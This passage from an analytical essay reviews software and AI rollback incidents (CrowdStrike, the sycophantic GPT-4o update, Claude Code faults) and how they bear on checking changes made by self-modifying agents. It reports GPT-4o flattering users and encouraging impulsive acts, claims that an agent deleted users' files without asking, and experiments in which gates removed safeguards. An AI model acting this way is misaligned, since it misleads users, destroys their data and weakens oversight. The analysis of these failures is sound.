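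CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition for this type of file had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The new file required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

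The automated tests had always used a wildcard in the 21st field, as had four earlier files of the same type that worked in real use. A validator checked the new file, but it was also built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. Melliar-Smith had warned of this weakness in recovery blocks, where a test can share the mistake it is supposed to catch.

CrowdStrike released the file without trying it on a small group first. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

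The withdrawal took 78 minutes and protected machines that connected afterwards, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could crash again before it received a corrected file. People at first repaired machines by hand, and automated methods followed on 22 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). About 99% of the usual number of machines were online by 29 July, ten days after the rollback. The outage grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*.

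### The GPT-4o update, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Within days OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it attributed the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

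The update changed the model's weights through further training. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The rules that Tayebati and colleagues' harness accepted one at a time may have interacted similarly.

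Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the good scores, despite the testers' unease.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

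By then, people had been using the update for several days in a product with 500 million weekly users. Restoring the old model couldn't take back the advice they had received, and neither account estimates how many people acted on it.

### Later withdrawals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two further series of faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers changes to the systems that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes in 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and related products. Neither series involved a change to the models' weights.

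| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for long inputs | From 5 August 2025; fix began on 4 September | Worse answers, for up to 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour |
| A faulty setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
| New code for choosing the next word | From late August 2025; rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | The most likely word sometimes dropped out |
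| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Word limits on answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A 3% drop in one evaluation |

User complaints prompted both investigations. In 2025, Anthropic found that its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults overlapped and affected different users, so together they looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

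The new code for choosing words exposed an older fault. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround because the most likely word occasionally disappeared. They removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding a second fault that nobody knew about. An agent that tidies its own code could likewise delete a line whose purpose it doesn't know.

The change that caused the fault with idle sessions passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

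The lower reasoning setting was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and the company had accepted this in return for faster answers. Many users disagreed with that trade-off. OpenAI misjudged its users in a similar way in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reports that complaints about GPT-5's style led OpenAI to offer GPT-4o to paying subscribers again. Testing the new versions against the companies' own standards would not have prevented either reversal, because users were objecting to those standards.

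Going back to an old model can also be slow. Microsoft returned Bing Image Creator to an earlier version of its underlying image model after users complained about quality. According to Tweakers' *Microsoft rolt Bing Image Creator terug naar eerdere versie na klachten*, the switch had already taken more than a week, and Microsoft expected it to take two or three more weeks.

### Damage outside the model

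An agent that can act on files and websites can do damage that restoring an earlier version of the agent does not repair. In July 2026, several users claimed that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files or databases without asking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautions that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. If the claims are right, restoring an older model would not bring the files back, though one of these users, a developer, expected to be fine because he had backups. A supervisor of such an agent needs restore points for the user's data as well as for the agent.

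A user's backups can't undo damage to another organisation. Kang and Kim recount the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could restore or switch off its model afterwards, but that wouldn't make the stolen credentials secret again. Neither the deletions nor the break-in is known to have resulted from an agent modifying itself, but a self-modified agent with the same access could do the same kinds of harm.

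### How often changes fail

The order against Knight shows that a rollback can spread a fault, but working out how often this happens would also require the number of rollbacks that went well. If a company publishes three failures, its failure rate could be 10% (out of 30 changes) or 0.01% (out of 30,000). Microsoft calls incidents as large as CrowdStrike's infrequent but gives no count.

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the sycophantic update was one of the five and each had the same chance of failing, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 0.5% to 72%.

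Published cases are also unrepresentative. Engineers rarely write a public report when a trial on a few machines exposes a bad change and they reverse it, so rollbacks probably work better than these accounts suggest. But the accounts also leave out harm that nobody has noticed. Sycophancy came to light because many people found it irritating, and a subtler fault in the same update might still be unknown.

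The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves and chose what to include. The SEC's order is more independent, but the SEC also judged Knight's precautions in hindsight.

### Undecidable cases or untested properties

In none of these cases did engineers fail because they faced an undecidable question. Their tests left something out, and a fairly ordinary check would have covered it:

| Case | What the tests left out | A check that would have covered it |
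|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Whether all eight servers had the new code | A second technician compares the servers |
| CrowdStrike | A specific value in the 21st field | Compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| GPT-4o | Sycophancy | A test for sycophancy before release |
| Claude Code, idle sessions | Several turns after an hour's break | A test of such a session |
| Claude Code, word limits | Tasks outside the usual evaluations | A broader set of evaluations |

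No procedure can decide for every program whether it will read past the end of a list, but in the CrowdStrike case, comparing 20 with 21 was enough. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a tool to make that comparison. It later added a check that runs on customers' machines and blocks any read past the end. Like the guard on Maria's browser, that check works whatever the next file contains.

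These checks look easier in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which one mattered. If each of 21 fields can hold either a wildcard or a specific value, there are about 2.1 million combinations. Testing each field once with a specific value takes only 21 tests and would have found this fault, but it could miss a fault that occurs only when two particular fields both hold specific values.

Sycophancy is also harder to check because, like tact, it has no formal definition, so OpenAI could at best have estimated it. The fault in Claude's word selection was the closest to a problem of computation. It appeared only with certain configurations and could vanish when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic avoided it by replacing a fast approximate method with an exact one, which was no longer much slower.

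Still, the absence of undecidable cases from these records is weak evidence that such cases don't matter. The harm would come from a careful gate blocking good changes, which outage reports don't record.

The failures resemble the experiments more than the proofs. In the work of So and colleagues, gates deleted safeguards because the score gave them no weight, and OpenAI's release tests gave no weight to sycophancy. But the experiments and a working self-modifying agent involve many more proposals than these companies had to judge. Anthropic's engineers took over a week to trace one fault among a few overlapping changes. At ten changes a day, Maria's assistant would have proposed at least 70 more in that time.
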